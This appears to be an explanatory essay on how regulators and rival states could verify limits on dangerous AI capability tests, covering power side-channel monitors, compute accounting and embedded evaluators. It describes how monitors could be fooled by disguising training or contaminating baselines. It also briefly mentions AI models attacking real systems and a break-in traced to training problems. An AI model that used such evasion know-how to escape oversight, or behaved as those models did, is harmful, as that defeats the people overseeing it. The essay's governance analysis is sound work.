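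In July 2025 Baker and colleagues judged that a determined government could evade the technical tools until researchers had made considerable progress. *Beyond Training* assessed twenty ways of monitoring or controlling inference in September 2026. Fifteen of them use technology that large companies already run commercially, so they are closer to ready for companies that cooperate, but none of the twenty was adequate against a capable state that operates the models itself.

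### Telling training from inference

To monitor each chip, Scher and colleagues would first determine whether it is training a model or running one. Several experiments in 2026 suggest that this is possible.

Rahman and Tajdari used nine readings that Nvidia chips already produce, such as power draw, temperature and memory use. With readings taken once a second, their program identified training with 98.2 per cent accuracy. Its accuracy was between 43 and 87 per cent on the hardest disguised cases. The readings also pass through software that the chip's owner controls, so the hardware would have to protect them from tampering.

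A sensor on the power cable avoids that problem. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the cables of one H200 chip and recorded it running 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work. They told training, inference and non-AI work apart with 97 per cent accuracy. Training stood out mostly when the chip updated the model's weights. The disguises they tried slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent, so hiding a run this way would be expensive.

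Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead recorded only the permitted work, so that the monitor would flag anything unfamiliar. The monitor caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference in one test, usually within a few seconds, and gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. But it can fail without warning if the owner contaminates the original recording. The experiment used one chip and a very small model.

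If each chip raised a false alarm every 8.8 hours, a site with 10,000 chips would produce about 27,000 a day. Inspectors could ignore alarms that came from only a few chips, since a large training run keeps thousands busy at once. That would be a sensible way to monitor a cap on training, but inspectors would miss anything as small as a test.

Inspectors might be able to detect a large training run with a power meter for the whole site, rather than a sensor on every chip. The chips in such a run compute together and then exchange results about once a second, so the site's power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, found that a site-wide meter could detect at least 96 per cent of undisguised runs. When runs used the best disguise they tried, it could still detect 87 per cent of them over a full day. These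 results come from simulated data, so they justify trying the method at a real site but don't establish that it works there.

### Telling a dangerous test from ordinary use

None of these experiments examined whether a dangerous test can be distinguished from other inference, and the sensors they used probably couldn't do it. A power sensor measures how much power a chip draws, which is much the same whether a model is answering a question about recovering a virus or one about baking bread. On Kimpson's monitor, a dangerous test would probably look like the inference the owner had declared.

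Inspectors would have to see the text that goes into and comes out of a model. They could ask the developer to keep records, then rerun a random sample of the work themselves. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports that Nvidia chips can reproduce a model's output exactly, under some conditions, if the developer has recorded details such as the exact weights and how many requests the chip handled together. The checking would need only tens to hundreds of ordinary processors. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also proposes rerunning a fraction of inference to check what developers report. This would catch a developer that lied about a few per cent of its inference, but it could miss a billion-token test, which may be a far smaller share.

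Suppose inspectors could screen all the text that models process with a program that flags 99 per cent of the text from dangerous tests and only 0.1 per cent of ordinary text. If dangerous tests made up one part in 60,000 of the total, only about 1.6 per cent of the flagged text would come from them. The rest would come from biology students, security engineers and other customers. People would have to read much of the flagged text to tell the tests from ordinary use, and *Beyond Training* points out that checking individual requests intrudes on users' privacy in a way that checking training runs does not.

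Reading the text may not reveal a test either, because a tester, a curious customer and a criminal can type the same prompt. Purpose is a poor basis for a rule separating testing from other use, just as it is for one separating testing from training. Repeated attempts at the same task might indicate a test, but developers also repeat tasks when they fix software or train a model to write code.

Tracking the model may be easier than tracking all computing. Baker and colleagues mention that a developer could encrypt a model's weights so that only chips with built-in monitoring could use them. Even the smallest use of the model would then leave a record, and inspectors would not have to pick out a test from the chips' other work. This seems the most promising technical idea for limiting tests of a secret model, although it depends on secure chips that don't yet exist. It can't work for a model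 whose weights are already public.

### Laboratories, contractors and staff

Some tests need more than chips. A laboratory trial with novices needs benches, supplies and many participants. A serious hacking test needs a cyber range, a simulated network on which people or models can practise attacks. Developers often hire contractors to build these ranges, as four of the largest did with Irregular. A regulator could require these contractors to report whom they work for and what they test.

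Nuclear inspectors use similar clues. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, lists monitoring purchases as one way to find secret nuclear work. But buying centrifuge parts is more suspicious than buying a cyber range, which companies also use to train their security staff. Biology laboratories pose the same problem. Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, recalls that early efforts to control biological weapons even considered restricting breweries, because weapons makers could use the same equipment. Lewis also cites a pharmaceutical plant in Sudan that the United States bombed after satellite images and soil samples seemed to link it to weapons. Physical clues can help inspectors decide where to look, but they are weak evidence of what people did there.

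Employees often know more than outsiders about a developer's tests. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to use, but how well they work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. If each person who knows of a forbidden test has an independent 2 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance that somebody does is about 64 per cent when 50 people know, as they might in a laboratory trial, and about 6 per cent when only three know. A prompting test can involve even fewer people, since one engineer can run it alone.

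Developers also keep records of their own tests, which is how Anthropic found its models' attacks on real systems. A regulator could require companies to keep such records for several years and could compare them with contractors' invoices. A company could omit a test it wanted to hide, but it would also have to keep the test out of every other record, including chip logs and staff messages.

### Evaluators with desks inside the company

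Outside evaluators who work inside a company could use all of these sources. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that the company had begun to give a team from METR, a non-profit testing organisation, access like an employee's. Anthropic explained that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people or competitors. Instead, it would let evaluators see the information and publish their conclusions. According to ABC News, Sam Altman had promised in September that OpenAI would also take in such evaluators.

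*Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes the terms of METR's access to Anthropic. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors. Anthropic can't stop METR from publishing its findings. It can require METR to remove a few kinds of information, such as customer data and details of how Anthropic builds its models, but METR may tell the public whether it thinks a removal was justified.

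Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders need this access because they used to see little more than the finished model shortly before release. The problems that led to the Hugging Face break-in started much earlier, during training. Apollo Research has a stake in this argument because it is preparing to become an embedded evaluator, but OpenAI's own account of the incident supports it.

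In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic and has only the authority that Anthropic chooses to give it. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies. Gyges wrote a month before Anthropic announced the METR arrangement, and METR's freedom to publish answers part of the criticism. The point about authority still holds. Anthropic compares the evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but unlike a bank, Anthropic can dismiss them.

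Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no settled way to pay them. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. A law could provide the missing authority and standards, and perhaps require every large developer to pay a fee into a common fund.

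These evaluators could probably confirm that a company had run the tests it promised. They might also hear about a forbidden test, particularly a large one that needed a budget and a team. But six people can't follow everything in a large company, and they would have little chance of noticing a test that one employee ran in an afternoon.

### Proving that a test took place, or that none did

A developer can prove that it carried out a required test by handing over the records, which would include the tasks, outputs, scores and a digital fingerprint of the model's weights. Inspectors could repeat part of the test and check that the fingerprint matched the model that customers use. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests that chips could produce receipts showing that a company was running the same model it had evaluated.

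Test records can't prove that the testers tried hard enough. A developer might also run a test several times and submit only the most reassuring result, so a regulator should require companies to register each test before it starts. Both problems affect the quality of a test, but inspectors can still read its records, repeat it and criticise it.

To prove that it ran no forbidden tests, a developer would have to account for everything its chips did. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* calls this "compute accounting". The developer shows that each piece of work was lawful and that together the pieces used the full capacity of its data centres, leaving none for a forbidden test.

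Compute accounting could work well for large training runs, but small errors matter much more for tests. If the accounts for a training run of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP were accurate to within 1 per cent, up to 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP could remain unexplained. That is only a hundredth of the training run, but it is enough for 600 tests of a billion tokens each. To rule out even one such test, the accounts would have to be accurate to within 0.002 per cent. Even if they accounted for every FLOP, an owner could record a test as ordinary inference and the totals would still add up.

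The accounts also cover only the computers that inspectors know about. Baker (2023) found that an early nuclear inspection system focused on declared plants and repeatedly missed undeclared ones. Iraq came close to building nuclear weapons despite those inspections, and governments then strengthened the system considerably. Undeclared AI tests would be even harder to find, because testing a published model requires only a copy of it and a few rented chips.

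A government could therefore enforce a ban on dangerous tests mostly against companies that test openly, on a large scale or with many employees. The ban might be worth having if the government mainly worried about a company training a secret model on dangerous tasks to find the model's limits, but it would be much less useful if the worry was what an individual might learn from a published model.

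### What inspectors might learn

Inspections also carry risks for those who allow them. Daley explains a problem that political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman see as a reason arms control is so rare. A state wants to see enough of its rival's activities to know that the rival is keeping an agreement, but the same access may reveal weaknesses that the first state could exploit in a war. The problem is worst when satellites and spies can't provide enough information from outside, and when forbidden and permitted work happen in the same building.

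Missile silos are relatively easy to monitor because they are large, stay in one place and have no civilian use. Biological weapons are much harder to monitor, since a fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or a weapon, and the company that owns it may have trade secrets to protect. Daley places large AI training sites between the two. They are big and use a lot of power, but the same chips may serve customers, intelligence agencies and the army. AI tests seem closer to the biological case, because they are small and resemble ordinary work.

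Daley argues that better monitoring can make the problem worse. Suppose the United States and China let each other record the power use of their large data centres. The method that Kimpson and colleagues tested needs at least two readings a second, so hourly averages would not be enough. But such detailed readings might also show how often a company starts new experiments, when its chips fail and how quickly the country could put those chips to military use. Both sides would have to assume that future AI systems could extract more from the stored data.

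Each side would then want to share less. With less data, each would find it harder to tell whether the other was cheating. Opponents of the agreement could cite that uncertainty to demand more access, which would increase the original fear of spying. If analysts become able to learn more from a sensor, there might therefore be fewer terms that both governments would accept.

Daley explains how this could happen but doesn't show that it usually does. Nearly all countries have agreed to disclose where their civilian nuclear plants are, and the United States and the Soviet Union even told each other the locations of their nuclear weapon bases. Baker (2023) concludes from this record that secrecy concerns would also be manageable for large-scale AI training if researchers first developed inspection methods that protect private data.

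That optimism is harder to extend to tests, because the evidence of a test is usually its transcript, which may itself be dangerous. A rival's inspector who read one to check compliance might learn how to attack unpatched software, whereas an inspector looking for an illegal training run might need to know only how much computation took place.

Daley recommends designing monitoring to show whether a party is complying and to reveal as little else as possible. The inspected side should also be able to check what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on. For tests, a program on a sealed computer might read the records and report only whether it found anything forbidden. Both sides would have to trust the program, though, and somebody would still have to read the records when it raised an alarm.

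### A regulator's powers and a rival's

A national regulator could verify limits on testing much more easily than a rival state could. It can question employees under oath, prosecute people who lie and require companies to keep records. It can also license contractors and give embedded evaluators a legal right to stay. Much of a test's sensitive content would remain in the country, which would reduce fears of foreign spying, although companies would still worry about leaks to competitors.

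Cloud companies, which rent out computing, can also help the regulator. Rahman and Tajdari distinguish a customer who rents chips from an owner who controls them. The customer can disguise a training run but can't easily alter the cloud company's own measurements. An owner could alter readings from its own chips, so inspectors would need hardware that prevents this.

In an agreement between rival states, a government may itself break the rules. Shavit points out that a government could force several companies to contribute a few chips each to one secret project, which would make inspecting any single company less useful. It could also punish employees who talked to foreign inspectors. Baker and colleagues discuss ways to protect whistleblowers from their own governments, but a promise of protection from abroad is less reassuring to someone whose family is still in the country.

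Governments would also have to want an agreement. Lewis wrote in August 2026 that China and Russia seemed unwilling to discuss AI's risks seriously with the United States, and that an agreement without China would have limited value. In Lewis's view, the arms control agreements that followed the Cuban missile crisis rested on a shared fear. The hotline for AI incidents requires much less of either government than letting a rival read its test records would.

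Rival states could more plausibly verify required tests than forbidden ones. Each country could run an agreed set of tasks on a declared model in a secure room while the other's inspectors watched, without access to the weights. The score is itself sensitive, so the two sides might agree to reveal only whether the model had passed. Even then, neither country could be sure that the other had tested its most capable model.
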